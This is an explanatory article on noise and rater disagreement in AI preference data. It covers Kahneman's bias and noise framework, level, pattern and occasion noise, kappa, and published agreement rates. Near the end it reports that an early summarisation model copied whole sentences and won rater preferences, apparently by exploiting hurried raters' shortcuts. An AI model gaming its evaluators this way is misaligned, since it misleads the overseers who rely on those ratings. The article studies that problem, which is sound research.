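# Noise in Human Judgement and Rater Disagreement in AI Preference Data

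## Preference labels and the idea of noise in judgement

A preference label records one person's choice between two answers that an AI system gave to the same request. Developers of AI assistants collect many of these labels because nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but most people can say which of two answers they find better. The people who choose, called raters, often disagree with one another.

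Researchers have long studied this sort of disagreement among doctors, judges and insurance staff. In 2021 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the management scholar Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein brought much of that work together in a book, *Noise: A Flaw in Human Judgment*. They argue that scatter in people's judgements is a kind of error distinct from a shared tendency to err in one direction. Their vocabulary fits preference labels well only in some respects.

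### From a choice to a reward model

To collect a preference label, a project sends a request, called a prompt, to an AI model, which generates two answers. A rater reads the prompt and both answers, usually with written guidelines, and picks the better one. The project stores the prompt, the two answers and the choice. Some projects also let the rater declare a tie or say how strong the preference is, and some ask for a ranking of several answers, which they then convert into pairs.

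Choosing between two options is easier for a rater than giving one a mark out of ten. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Sibony says that relative judgements tend to be less noisy than absolute ones. In staff appraisals, for example, two managers may mean different things by a "four", but they will probably agree on which of two colleagues has the better relationship skills.

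Training an assistant takes far more verdicts than raters can supply, so developers first fit a second model, the reward model, to the labels. It takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, the score. In the usual set-up, which goes back to work on paired comparisons by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry in 1952, the gap between two scores fixes the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

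$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

$r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, a gap of 1 gives 73 per cent and a gap of 2 gives 88 per cent. Training on the labels adjusts the model to raise the chosen answer's score relative to the other's, with a larger adjustment where the model had given the rater's choice a low probability. Once fitted, the reward model can score answers that no rater has seen, and developers train the assistant to produce answers that score highly.

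A single label does not show whether a second rater would have chosen the same answer. When only one rater labels each pair of answers, as is often the case, the data set contains no direct evidence of disagreement.

### Two kinds of error

*Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an excerpt from Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's book, describes four teams of five friends at a shooting range. Each team shares one rifle, and each member fires once. Team A's shots cluster around the bull's-eye. Team B is biased, and its shots land consistently to one side, perhaps because the gunsight is bent. Team C is noisy, and its shots scatter widely around the centre. Team D is both biased and noisy, and its shots scatter widely around a point that is off target. An onlooker can predict roughly where Team B's next shot would land and guess at a cause, but Team C's pattern allows no such prediction and suggests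 no interesting cause.

Bias, then, is the average error of a set of judgements. Noise is, in the words Kahneman used in WBUR's *How To Cut Through The 'Noise' That Hinders Human Judgment* (2021), "unwanted variability in judgments that should be identical". A simple identity links the two to total error:

$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{noise}^2$$

Noise here means the standard deviation of the errors. Character Lab's *Noise* reprints an exercise from the book that makes it easy to check that mean squared error equals bias squared plus noise squared. In the exercise, you try to stop a stopwatch at ten-second intervals without looking at it. Suppose four attempts come out at 7, 7, 11 and 11 seconds. Their average is 9, so the bias is −1. Every attempt is 2 seconds from that average, so the noise is 2. The errors are −3, −3, +1 and +1, and the mean of their squares (9,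 9, 1 and 1) is 5, which equals 1 + 4.

Kahneman told Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*, that the equation is "completely trivial" yet extremely important, and the same four numbers show why. Removing the bias by adding a second to each attempt lowers the mean squared error from 5 to 4. Halving the noise and leaving the bias unchanged (8, 8, 10, 10) lowers it from 5 to 2. An organisation that tries to reduce only bias may therefore be working on the smaller source of error.

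The identity assumes that errors in both directions do harm, which the economist Steve Levitt questioned in a 2021 conversation with Kahneman that Freakonomics later rebroadcast. Levitt said that a defendant who deserves five years in prison but gets three or seven at random gains as much in one case as he loses in the other. Levitt added that he himself would not pay much to avoid that lottery. Kahneman replied that most people think justice requires the same sentence for the same crime. Levitt accepted that errors in both directions do harm in insurance, where a company loses money if its price is too low and loses customers if its price is too high. How much harm noise does therefore depends on what the judgements are for.

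### The underwriters' audit

Kahneman's interest in noise also began in insurance. He was working with a large insurance company whose underwriters, the employees who set the price of a policy, were interchangeable from the firm's point of view. The firm assigned them to cases essentially at random, as he explained in Council on Foreign Relations' *A Conversation With Daniel Kahneman*. The company's staff wrote a set of realistic cases. The policies were expensive and insured financial firms against fraud, according to Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019). Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our Big Problem* dates the study to 2015 and puts the number of underwriters at 48. Each underwriter read the same cases and set a premium in dollars. Kahneman and his colleagues call this kind of study a noise audit.

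To measure the scatter, they took two underwriters at random, computed the difference between their premiums and divided it by the average of the two. Executives at the company expected a figure of about 10 per cent. The median turned out to be 55 per cent, as strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* (2021) reports from the book. Two quotes of $9,500 and $16,700 lie that far apart: the difference is $7,200 and the average $13,100. Claims adjusters, who decide what the company should pay out, differed by a median of 43 per cent. (In talks before the book appeared, Kahneman gave rounder figures of about 50 per cent for both groups.)

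One company's underwriters are limited evidence for general claims, but Sibony described a similar result at an investment firm in the McKinsey Quarterly interview. The firm gave all its analysts the same company accounts and found an average difference of 44 per cent between any two valuations. The expectation of 10 per cent is also widespread. It was the median answer when Kahneman and his co-authors put a similar question to 828 senior executives in various industries. Estimates of what the noise cost the insurer are much less certain, because they are guesses from inside the company. strategy+business quotes the book's figure of hundreds of millions of dollars a year, which came from one senior executive, while Kahneman told Levitt that the company put it at probably over a billion.

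Kahneman said at the Council on Foreign Relations that experience did not reduce the variability and that the company had never suspected a problem. He explained that a professional believes she sees a case correctly, respects her colleagues, and so assumes they would see it the same way. Sibony told WBUR that ordinary work does little to correct this assumption, because a judge never hears what sentence another judge would have given the same defendant. Raters who work alone on separate batches of answers are in much the same position.

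### Judgement and taste

The differences between underwriters counted as noise because the company wanted one price for the same risk. *Noise*, a magazine article by Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues that preceded the book, describes a customer who accidentally sent the same application to two offices of a financial services firm. Employees in the same role should have been interchangeable, but the two offices returned very different quotes, and the customer took the business to a competitor.

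Variability counts as noise only if the people judging are interchangeable and they expect what the book calls "bounded disagreement" (a phrase highlighted in getAbstract's summary). In a matter of judgement, competent people expect to differ somewhat, but would take a very large difference as a sign that something had gone wrong. By contrast, people doing a sum expect to agree exactly, and people comparing favourite films expect no agreement and would find it dull. Kahneman told Nesterak that variety is valuable among film reviewers and in teams of specialists, whose members should see different sides of a problem.

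Whether choosing between two AI answers is a matter of judgement or taste depends largely on the prompt. A request for the boiling point of ethanol invites a different kind of disagreement from a request for a love poem. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) makes a similar distinction within labelling work. It classes disagreement caused by lapses of attention or unclear guidelines as noise, to be remedied by correcting the mistakes or improving the task. When raters have to draw on their own beliefs and experiences, it classes their disagreement as "signal" and recommends that researchers capture and analyse it. The two are ends of a spectrum, and researchers have to decide where their own task falls.

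*Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making*, a review of the medical literature, distinguishes predictive judgements, which aim at a true value even if nobody ever learns it, from evaluative judgements, which have no such value. The question "Which answer is better?" often calls for both kinds of judgement, because one answer may contain a factual mistake and also be more pleasant to read than the other.

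### Measuring noise without the right answer

An auditor can measure noise without knowing the true value, though she needs it to measure bias. Kahneman and colleagues illustrate this by showing the targets from the back, where the bull's-eye is hidden. Nobody can tell from there whether Team A or Team B shot better, but anyone can see that Teams C and D scattered their shots. An error is a judgement minus the true value, and the true value is the same for everyone who judges the same case, so the errors vary exactly as much as the judgements do. For example, the four stopwatch readings have a noise of 2 seconds whether the target was 10 seconds or 30.

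The same reasoning works for preference labels. Suppose a label is 1 when a rater chooses answer A and 0 when a rater chooses answer B, and 70 per cent of a large pool of raters choose A. The average label is 0.7 and the variance, which is the square of the noise, is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. If A is the better answer, the bias is −0.3 and the mean squared error is 0.09 + 0.21 = 0.30. If B is better, the bias is 0.7 and the mean squared error is 0.49 + 0.21 = 0.70. In both cases the noise term is 0.21 and the mean squared error equals the share of raters who chose wrongly. This assumes that one answer is in fact better, which is far from obvious for the love poem.

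Low noise does not guarantee accurate labels. If every rater picks the longer answer out of habit, their labels will agree perfectly but may all be wrong.

*A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* examined a related kind of AI data, two sets of test questions whose answer keys come from human labels, and found non-trivial noise in both. The noise shifted the estimated performance of people and of systems such as ChatGPT, often by statistically significant margins. Those labels concern common sense, where disagreement ought to be small, so the finding does not apply directly to preference labels.

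### Agreement, with and without chance

Labelling projects usually report inter-rater agreement rather than a variance. In its simplest form, this is the percentage of the time that two different raters give the same label to the same case, and it can be calculated from the variance. In the pool where 70 per cent choose A, the variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Two raters picked at random disagree with twice that probability, 0.42, and so agree 58 per cent of the time.

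A bare percentage flatters the raters, because two people who flip coins will agree on half of all pairs. In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction, kappa, for two raters who label the same cases:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement that would arise by chance if each rater kept to his or her own overall frequencies but chose without regard to the case. Take two raters who judge the same 100 pairs of answers:

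| | Rater 2 chose the first answer | Rater 2 chose the second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 chose the first answer | 40 | 20 |
| Rater 1 chose the second answer | 10 | 30 |

The raters agree on 40 + 30 = 70 of the 100 pairs, so $p_o$ is 0.70. Rater 1 chose the first answer 60 per cent of the time and Rater 2 chose it 50 per cent. By chance they would both choose the first answer in 0.6 × 0.5 = 30 per cent of cases and both choose the second in 0.4 × 0.5 = 20 per cent, so $p_e$ is 0.50. Kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and a negative value means less.

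Chance agreement depends on how often raters use each option, so the same percentage agreement can give different kappas. If both raters chose the first answer 90 per cent of the time, they would agree 82 per cent of the time by chance, and an observed agreement of 85 per cent would give a kappa of only 0.17. Projects that shuffle the order of the two answers mostly avoid this, because each rater then picks the first answer about half the time. Kappa is then roughly twice the proportion of agreement, minus one. If raters can also choose a tie and use all three options equally, chance agreement falls to a third, and 70 per cent agreement gives a kappa of 0.55.

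Cohen's formula needs two raters who both judge everything, and labelling projects seldom look like that. Krippendorff's alpha, after the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, works with any number of raters and with gaps in the data. It starts from disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if all the labels were shuffled among the cases. For the table above they are 0.30 and about 0.50, so alpha is again about 0.40. Alpha also works for ratings on a scale, where a 4 against a 5 can be counted as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5.

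A value of 0.40 can arise for different reasons. Two raters could produce it because they hold firm and opposite views on long answers, or because their attention wanders even though their standards are identical. Distinguishing these cases requires dividing noise into its sources, which the book calls level, pattern and occasion noise.

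## How disagreement divides into level, pattern and occasion noise

The division into level, pattern and occasion noise comes from work on numerical judgements such as insurance premiums and prison terms. It therefore applies directly to ratings, in which a rater scores a single answer, but needs some adapting for choices between two answers.

### A score as a sum of effects

Suppose several raters score the same answers out of ten, then come back another day and score them all again. The score that rater $j$ gives to answer $i$ on occasion $t$ is a sum of five terms:

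$$x_{ijt} = \mu + c_i + r_j + s_{ij} + o_{ijt}$$

The grand mean, $\mu$, is the average of all the scores. The case effect, $c_i$, is answer $i$'s average score minus the grand mean. The rater effect, $r_j$, is rater $j$'s average score minus the grand mean, so it is positive for a lenient rater and negative for a harsh one. The rater-by-case effect, $s_{ij}$, is rater $j$'s particular and repeatable reaction to answer $i$. It is what remains of the rater's average score for that answer after subtracting the grand mean, the case effect and the rater effect. The occasion effect, $o_{ijt}$, is a single score minus the same rater's average for the same answer.

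The case effect is not noise, since a project collects ratings precisely to learn which answers are better. Noise is the scatter of scores around each answer's own average, and only $r_j$, $s_{ij}$ and $o_{ijt}$ contribute to it. To measure it, add these three effects for every score, square the sum and take the average (marked by a bar):

$$\overline{(r_j + s_{ij} + o_{ijt})^2} = \overline{r_j^2} + \overline{s_{ij}^2} + \overline{o_{ijt}^2}$$

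Squaring also produces products such as $2r_js_{ij}$, but these average to zero. A rater's $s_{ij}$ terms sum to zero across the answers, because $r_j$ already includes that rater's average, and the $o_{ijt}$ terms sum to zero within each rater's scores for one answer.

The three averages on the right are the squares of level noise, stable pattern noise and occasion noise. The book groups stable pattern noise and occasion noise together as pattern noise, which gives two equations:

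$$\text{system noise}^2 = \text{level noise}^2 + \text{pattern noise}^2$$

$$\text{pattern noise}^2 = \text{stable pattern noise}^2 + \text{occasion noise}^2$$

*Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024) applies this scheme to contouring, the step in radiotherapy where a doctor outlines the volume to treat. An oncologist who outlines larger volumes than her colleagues for every patient adds to level noise, while one who does so only for particular tumour subtypes adds to pattern noise. Tiredness and time pressure add occasion noise.

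### A worked example

Here are invented scores from three raters, each of whom scored three answers on two occasions:

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Rater's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 9, 7 | 6, 8 | 10, 8 | 8 |
| Rater 2 | 1, 3 | 8, 6 | 5, 7 | 5 |
| Rater 3 | 3, 1 | 3, 5 | 10, 8 | 5 |
| Answer's average | 4 | 6 | 8 | 6 |

Rater 1 averages 8, which is 2 points above the grand mean of 6, and the other raters each average 1 point below it. The squares of these rater effects are 4, 1 and 1, which average 2. Level noise is the square root of that, about 1.4 points.

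Stable pattern noise comes from the gap between the average score a rater gave an answer and the score expected from the answer's quality and the rater's leniency alone. Answer 1 averages 4 and Rater 1 is lenient by 2 points, so the expected score is 6. Rater 1 actually averaged 8 on that answer, so the rater-by-case effect is +2. Each rater has one favourite with an effect of +2 (Answer 2 for Rater 2, Answer 3 for Rater 3) and an effect of −1 for each of the other answers. These effects add up to zero along every row and down every column. *Book review* (Hai-Jew, 2023) quotes a passage from the book explaining that they still contribute to noise because the calculation squares them. The average square is again 2, so stable pattern noise is also about 1.4 points.

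Each score lies 1 point from the average of the two scores in its cell, so occasion noise is 1 point. Squared system noise should then be 2 + 2 + 1 = 5. Calculating it directly from the scores gives the same result. The six scores for Answer 1 have a variance of 9, and the six for Answer 2 and the six for Answer 3 each have a variance of 3, so the average variance is 5.

The square of system noise is the sum of the squares of its components. System noise here is therefore about 2.2 points, not the 3.8 points you would get by adding 1.4, 1.4 and 1. Shares of noise are calculated from the squares, so level noise and stable pattern noise account for 40 per cent each and occasion noise for 20 per cent.

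In an invented table, one can trace a single score to its sources. Rater 1's 9 for Answer 1, for example, is 6 − 2 + 2 + 2 + 1. A real score comes without this breakdown. Noise is a statistical property of many judgements of the same kind, and Kahneman told Nesterak that it makes no sense to say noise produced the error in one particular judgement.

The shares determine how much a second judgement reduces noise. Suppose a project averages two scores per answer. If both come from the same rater, averaging halves only the occasion term, and squared noise falls from 5 to 4.5. If the second score comes from another rater, drawn from a large pool with the same noise, averaging halves all three terms, and squared noise falls to 2.5. Asking the same rater again therefore gives a fifth of the reduction (0.5 against 2.5), which equals occasion noise's share of the total.

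The psychologists Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people the same question twice and concluded that making a second guess yourself brings about a tenth of the gain from getting another person's opinion, a figure Hai-Jew quotes from the book. By the reasoning above, occasion noise made up roughly a tenth of the squared noise in those guesses. The gain was much larger when people waited before guessing again, which suggests that remembering their first guess had hidden some of the occasion noise.

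### Sixteen offenders and 208 judges

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein illustrate level and pattern noise with a study of American federal judges. In *Sentence Decisionmaking*, Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues (1981) studied how much a sentence depended on the judge. Interviewers visited 264 judges in the autumn of 1979, and the main analysis covers 208 of them. Every judge sentenced the same sixteen imaginary offenders, which makes this a crossed design, where every rater judges every case.

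Each judge received seven facts about an offender: the crime (bank robbery or fraud), age, criminal record, role in the crime, whether they pleaded guilty or went to trial, the sum involved, and either the use of a weapon or membership of a criminal organisation. Clancy and colleagues gave each fact one of two values, such as no criminal record versus a dozen arrests and four convictions, and balanced them across the cases. Judges could combine prison, supervision and a fine as they liked.

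The average prison term was 84 months, or seven years. The table below shows how Clancy and colleagues divided the variance of the prison terms. The column in years comes from dividing their sums of squares by the 3,328 sentences (208 judges times 16 cases) and taking the square root.

| Source of variance in prison terms | Share | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between the cases | 45% | 3.9 years |
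| Differences between the judges' averages (level noise) | 21% | 2.7 years |
| Judge-by-case effects (pattern noise) | 34% | 3.4 years |

System noise was therefore about 4.3 years, compared with an average sentence of seven years. More than half of the variance in prison terms did not come from differences that the judges as a group saw between the offenders.

A Next Big Idea Club summary of the book says that two randomly chosen judges in the same study differed by 3.5 years. This gap is a different statistic from a standard deviation, but the figures do not match exactly. If the sentences followed a bell curve, system noise of 4.3 years would imply an average gap of about 4.9 years. Very long sentences may explain part of the difference, because the standard deviation squares each sentence's distance from the mean and so gives them extra weight. In one case, the average sentence was 1.1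 years and one judge chose 15 years.

In a subsample of 116 judges, factors unrelated to the cases accounted for about 40 per cent of the level noise, which is the variation in judges' average prison terms. Most of these factors were beliefs about what punishment is for and how well the system achieves it. Judges who called themselves liberal gave shorter terms, and judges in the South gave longer ones. The type of crime accounted for more of the pattern noise than any other single fact Clancy and colleagues could trace it to, because judges differed over how seriously to take fraud compared with robbery.

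The mix of level and pattern noise also depended on what the judges had to decide. For the length of the prison term, level noise accounted for 21 per cent of the variance and the interaction term for 34 per cent. For the decision whether to imprison, the figures were 10 and 53 per cent. One reason may be that a yes-or-no decision reflects less of a judge's general severity, since a harsh judge can do no more than choose prison.

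Such figures may not describe real courts well. Clancy and colleagues conceded that judges might have disagreed less if they had been given more than seven facts, and they advised readers to treat the numbers as indications. The criminologist Andrzej Uhl objects more strongly, according to the Cambridge Institute of Criminology. He calls answers about hypothetical offenders "cheap talk" because a busy judge who skims the case suffers no consequences, so a researcher may mistake inattention for real inconsistency.

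Uhl and Justin Pickett studied a setting with higher stakes, Poland's judicial exam, in which several hundred candidates spend six hours sentencing the same offender from a detailed file. The candidates still disagreed widely. In the results, published in December 2025, 54 per cent chose a suspended prison sentence, 30 per cent community service, 9 per cent immediate prison and 5 per cent a fine. Inattention therefore seems unlikely to account for most of the noise among judges. But each candidate sentenced only one offender, so the exam cannot show whether those who gave harsh sentences are harsh in general or took a harsh view of this offender.

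### Generalizability theory

The statistics behind this division are much older than the book. The educational psychologist Lee Cronbach and his colleagues set them out in 1972 as generalizability theory, which educational researchers use to study exam marking. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) explains that earlier test theory put all measurement error into a single term. Generalizability theory estimates a separate variance for each source of error, such as raters, tasks and occasions. Researchers can then calculate how many raters or tasks a future exam would need to reach a given reliability.

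Level noise is the variance component for raters, and stable pattern noise is the component for the interaction between raters and cases. Occasion noise covers whatever changes from one occasion to the next.

Generalizability theory also treats the raters in a study as a sample from a larger pool, which changes the estimates. In the worked example, the two scores in each cell are 2 points apart, so each is 1 point from their average. But the scores are likely to be closer to their own average than to the rater's long-run average, so the standard correction raises squared occasion noise from 1 to 2. Some of this noise also remains in the averages used to calculate level and stable pattern noise. Correcting for that and for the small number of raters and answers gives a squared level noise of 1.5 and a squared stable pattern noise of 3.5. Squared system noise, the sum of all three, is therefore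 7 instead of 5.

Three raters and three answers are far too few for a reliable estimate. With 208 judges and sixteen cases, the correction only lowers level noise from 2.7 to 2.5 years and raises pattern noise from 3.4 to 3.5 years.

### Why one label per rater and case is not enough

Suppose the project in the worked example had collected only one score from each rater for each answer, and the scores were 8, 7 and 9 from Rater 1; 2, 7 and 6 from Rater 2; and 2, 4 and 9 from Rater 3. These are the averages in the table, so the calculation again gives rater effects of +2, −1 and −1, and each rater again has one answer at +2 and two at −1. Those leftovers might be lasting reactions that would return the next day, or they might equally be momentary slips by raters with no lasting preferences beyond their general leniency. With a single score per cell, the data contain only the sum $s_{ij} +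 o_{ij}$, and no calculation can separate the two terms.

Adding raters or cases does not separate stable pattern noise from occasion noise. Clancy and colleagues had 3,328 sentences but no repeats, so their 3.4 years of pattern noise combines the two in unknown proportions. Song and colleagues' study of exam marking, in which two human and seven AI raters scored 120 essays by 30 students, has the same limitation. Its component for a rater's reaction to a particular student on a particular task also includes the residual, which contains any momentary slips.

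Clancy and colleagues knew that they had not measured what they called intrajudge disparity, the instability of one judge's sentences over time. The equations suggest that their results did not understate the true extent of disparity as a result, though they concluded that the results probably did. A judge's momentary variation had already affected the sentences that the interviewers collected, so it was part of the total, but its share was unknown.

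The balanced design offers a clue to how much of the judge-by-case variance was momentary. If all of it were, its 34 per cent of the variance in prison terms would spread evenly over the fifteen independent comparisons among the sixteen cases, and the judges' differing responses to each fact about the offender would account for about 2.3 per cent. Their differing responses to the type of crime accounted for 11.7 per cent and to the criminal record for 4.8 per cent, so at least part of the pattern noise was consistent from one case to the next.

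However, consistency within one interview is weaker evidence of a lasting trait than consistency over months. A judge who had just read about a notorious fraud might have been harsh in all eight fraud cases that afternoon but not a week later. A bad mood lasting the whole interview would have raised all sixteen sentences and so counted as level noise. In a study done in a single sitting, passing states can look like lasting traits, and repeating cases within that sitting would not help.

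Clancy and colleagues give an invented table in which three judges sentence identical cases at three different times. Judge Y gives five years every time, while Judge Z gives four, six and two. With this data we can separate occasion noise from stable differences between judges, but because the cases are identical, we can't separate level noise from stable pattern noise. Judge Y, for example, may be harsh in general or only towards this crime. Separating all three kinds of noise requires several raters, several different cases and repeats on different occasions.

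Repeated judgements are easier to obtain when the judge is an AI system. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) applies generalizability theory to language models that grade the output of other models. His equation has separate terms for the item, the interaction of item and judge, and the variation between repeated calls with identical settings. A language model does not remember an earlier call unless someone includes it in the prompt, but a human rater may well remember an earlier judgement. According to a passage Hai-Jew quotes from the book, people who recognise a problem repeat their earlier answer, partly to save effort and partly to be consistent.

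In Messing's safety example, where three AI judges assessed 141 answers, variation between repeated calls was large for single items but contributed less than 0.5 per cent of the variance of the overall average. Differences between the judges contributed 43.8 per cent. Variation between calls averages out over many items, but a judge's general severity affects every item and averages out only with more judges. Two data sets with the same amount of noise can therefore improve by very different amounts as they grow.

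### From scores to choices

If a rater forms an impression of each of two answers in the same way as a score, the preference label depends on the difference between the two scores:

$$x_A - x_B = (c_A - c_B) + (s_{jA} - s_{jB}) + (o_{jA} - o_{jB})$$

The rater effect $r_j$ has disappeared because a harsh rater takes the same amount off both answers, so harshness cannot change the choice. In the worked example, Rater 1 scores 3 points higher than the others on average, but subtracting 3 from all of Rater 1's scores would not change any of their preferences. The occasion effect remains, and Rater 1 would give opposite preference labels on the two occasions, scoring Answer 1 above Answer 2 on the first (9 against 6) and below it on the second (7 against 8).

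Choices also remove one kind of pattern noise. A cautious rater who squeezes every score into the range from 5 to 7 scores poor answers higher than colleagues do and good answers lower. In the sum of effects, this appears as rater-by-case effects, because the gap between the cautious rater and the others varies with the answer. But squeezing the scores doesn't change the order in which the rater ranks the answers, so the rater's choices stay the same.

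The level noise that remains is a rater's constant tendency toward one label, whatever the two answers are. Some raters may pick the answer shown first more often than their colleagues do, and some may call ties more readily if the project allows them. A preference for long answers is stable pattern noise instead, because the longer answer comes first in some pairs and second in others, so the preference pushes the rater's label in different directions.

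How a rater's lean towards the first answer shows up in the data depends on whether the project keeps or swaps the order of the answers when it repeats a pair. If answer A comes first both times, the lean favours A both times and looks like a stable preference for A. If the project swaps the order, the lean favours A on one occasion and B on the other, which looks like a change of mind.

### Disagreement with others and with oneself

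Medicine has older names for disagreement with others and with oneself. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* broadly divides noise into inter-rater reliability, which is consistency among different people, and intra-rater reliability, which is one person's consistency over time. For preference labels, a simple formula connects the two.

For a given pair of answers, A and B, rater $j$ chooses A with probability $p_j$. We can think of $p_j$ as the share of times the rater would choose A if they judged the pair many times under ordinary working conditions and forgot it in between. If the rater judges the pair twice, they will choose A and then B with probability $p_j(1-p_j)$, and B and then A with the same probability, so their two choices will differ with probability $2p_j(1-p_j)$. A rater who chooses A 90 per cent of the time will contradict themselves in 18 per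 cent of repeats, and one who is completely undecided will do so in half.

Two different raters, $j$ and $k$, disagree if one chooses A and the other B. The probability of that is $p_j(1-p_k) + p_k(1-p_j)$, which one can rearrange as

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[2p_j(1-p_j) + 2p_k(1-p_k)\right] + (p_j - p_k)^2$$

The expression in square brackets, once halved, is the average of the two raters' disagreement with themselves. The rest is the squared gap between their probabilities. Between two raters picked at random, the average squared gap is twice the variance of $p$ across raters. (The same is true of any quantity: two independent draws differ, in squared terms, by twice the variance on average.) Averaging over all raters and all pairs of answers gives

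$$B = W + 2V$$

where $B$ is the disagreement between different raters, $W$ is the disagreement of raters with themselves, and $V$ is the variance of $p$ across raters, averaged over pairs of answers. Dividing everything by two brings back the equations for ratings: $B/2$ is squared system noise, $W/2$ is squared occasion noise, and $V$ is squared level noise plus squared stable pattern noise.

The share of disagreement due to occasion noise is therefore

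$$\frac{W}{B} = \frac{1 - \text{intra-rater agreement}}{1 - \text{inter-rater agreement}}$$

Nobody needs to know any single rater's $p$ to calculate this ratio. Two agreement rates are enough.

An invented project shows how the formula works. A quarter of its pairs concern plain facts, and every rater chooses the better answer 90 per cent of the time. Half the pairs set a long answer against a short one. On these, half the raters choose the long answer 90 per cent of the time and the other half choose it 10 per cent of the time. In the remaining quarter, the answers are almost equally good and every rater is undecided.

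| Kind of pair | Share of pairs | Same rater disagrees ($W$) | Stable differences ($2V$) | Two raters disagree ($B$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fact | 25% | 18% | 0% | 18% |
| Long against short | 50% | 18% | 32% | 50% |
| Almost equal | 25% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| All pairs | 100% | 26% | 16% | 42% |

The project would report an inter-rater agreement of 58 per cent. Occasion noise accounts for 26 of the 42 percentage points of disagreement, or 62 per cent, and stable differences account for the other 38 per cent. Two raters disagree equally often on the long-against-short pairs, where they hold firm and opposite views, and on the almost equal pairs, where they have no view. Only repeated judgements can distinguish the two cases.

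A project that reports kappa instead of raw agreement can still find the ratio, as long as chance agreement is the same in both comparisons. With chance agreement of 50 per cent, kappa is 0.16 between raters and 0.48 within raters, so the ratio is again (1 − 0.48)/(1 − 0.16) = 0.62.

The formula also shows that level noise in paired choices tends to be small unless some raters lean very heavily. If half of the raters choose the first answer 60 per cent of the time and the other half choose it 50 per cent of the time, the variance of $p$ is 0.0025, and the difference in lean adds only half a percentage point to disagreement. If a tie is allowed as a third option, the squared gap becomes half the sum of the squared gaps for each option.

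If raters stopped wavering, disagreement would fall by less than the 62 per cent figure suggests. Even if every rater with a 90 per cent preference became completely consistent, the two camps would still disagree on half of the long-against-short pairs. Those pairs make up half the data, so disagreement could not fall below 25 per cent. The 16 per cent in the table is lower because wavering hides some of the stable difference, as when a rater who usually prefers long answers sides with the other camp by accident.

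Common ways of modelling labels correspond to the extreme values of the ratio, 0 and 1, and where a real project falls between them has to be measured. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) describes a subjective model that treats every label as a valid judgement, free from noise, so labels vary only because people differ. Every $p$ is then 0 or 1, so $W$ and the ratio are both zero. If instead all raters share the same opinion of a pair and make random slips at the same rate, $V$ is zero and the ratio is 1.

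### What the ratio assumes

The formula has an advantage over simpler models because it allows each rater to be less consistent on some pairs than on others. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), for example, separates a rater's "stable response set" from rating errors, but assumes that error rates are constant across raters. Difficult pairs can produce both stable differences between raters and inconsistency within a single rater. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), which separates the difficulty of an item from an annotator's stable tendencies and from "situational noise" between sessions, gives the example of a sentence about a bird in a cage that can talk. One rater may decide on Monday that the bird can talk and on Friday that the cage can, while two others may keep opposite readings all week.

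The ratio requires independent judgements. If raters confer or see one another's labels, they will disagree less than they would on their own, and the share of occasion noise will be too high. If a rater judges a pair twice within an hour, the same mood may affect both judgements, and the share will be too low. If the gap is long, the rater's standards may change permanently, which also adds to $W$ and is wrongly counted as occasion noise.

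Memory has a similar effect to a shared mood. Suppose the raters in the invented project recognise 30 per cent of the repeated pairs and repeat their earlier answers. Their measured disagreement with themselves falls from 26 to about 18 per cent, and the apparent share of occasion noise falls from 62 to 43 per cent. Without a correction for memory, the measured ratio is more likely to be too low than too high.

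Finally, both agreement rates must come from the same raters and the same pairs of answers. If the invented project had repeated only its factual pairs, it would have divided 18 by 42 and got a share of 43 per cent. Repeating only the almost equal pairs would have meant dividing 50 by 42, which gives 119 per cent, an impossible share. The danger is greatest when the two rates come from different publications, because a mismatch that gives a figure below 100 per cent looks like an ordinary result.

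## What published agreement rates show and do not show

The papers behind the best-known preference data sets usually report how often raters agree with one another, or with the researchers who hired them, but not intra-rater agreement. When raters choose between two answers, most of the published rates lie between 60 and 80 per cent, where coin-flipping would give 50 per cent. These rates do not justify ranking projects by them, or concluding from 73 per cent agreement that 27 per cent of the labels are wrong.

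### The early figures

The oldest agreement rates look the worst. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to continue passages from books in a cheerful or vivid style and to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. Raters from Scale AI picked the best of four outputs, so guessing would give 25 per cent agreement. The raters matched the researchers' choice 38 per cent of the time for cheerful continuations and 46 per cent for Reddit summaries. The researchers matched one another only about 60 per cent of the time. Ziegler and colleagues put this partly down to the many comparisons between similar outputs from a single model, where even people who understood the task in the same way and tried to be consistent disagreed.

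The raters also wanted something different from what the researchers wanted. One model copied whole sentences in 71 per cent of its output for Reddit posts, yet raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 96 per cent of comparisons. Copied sentences are usually accurate and easy to check, so raters in a hurry may have looked mainly for copying. Inter-rater agreement alone would not have revealed this problem.

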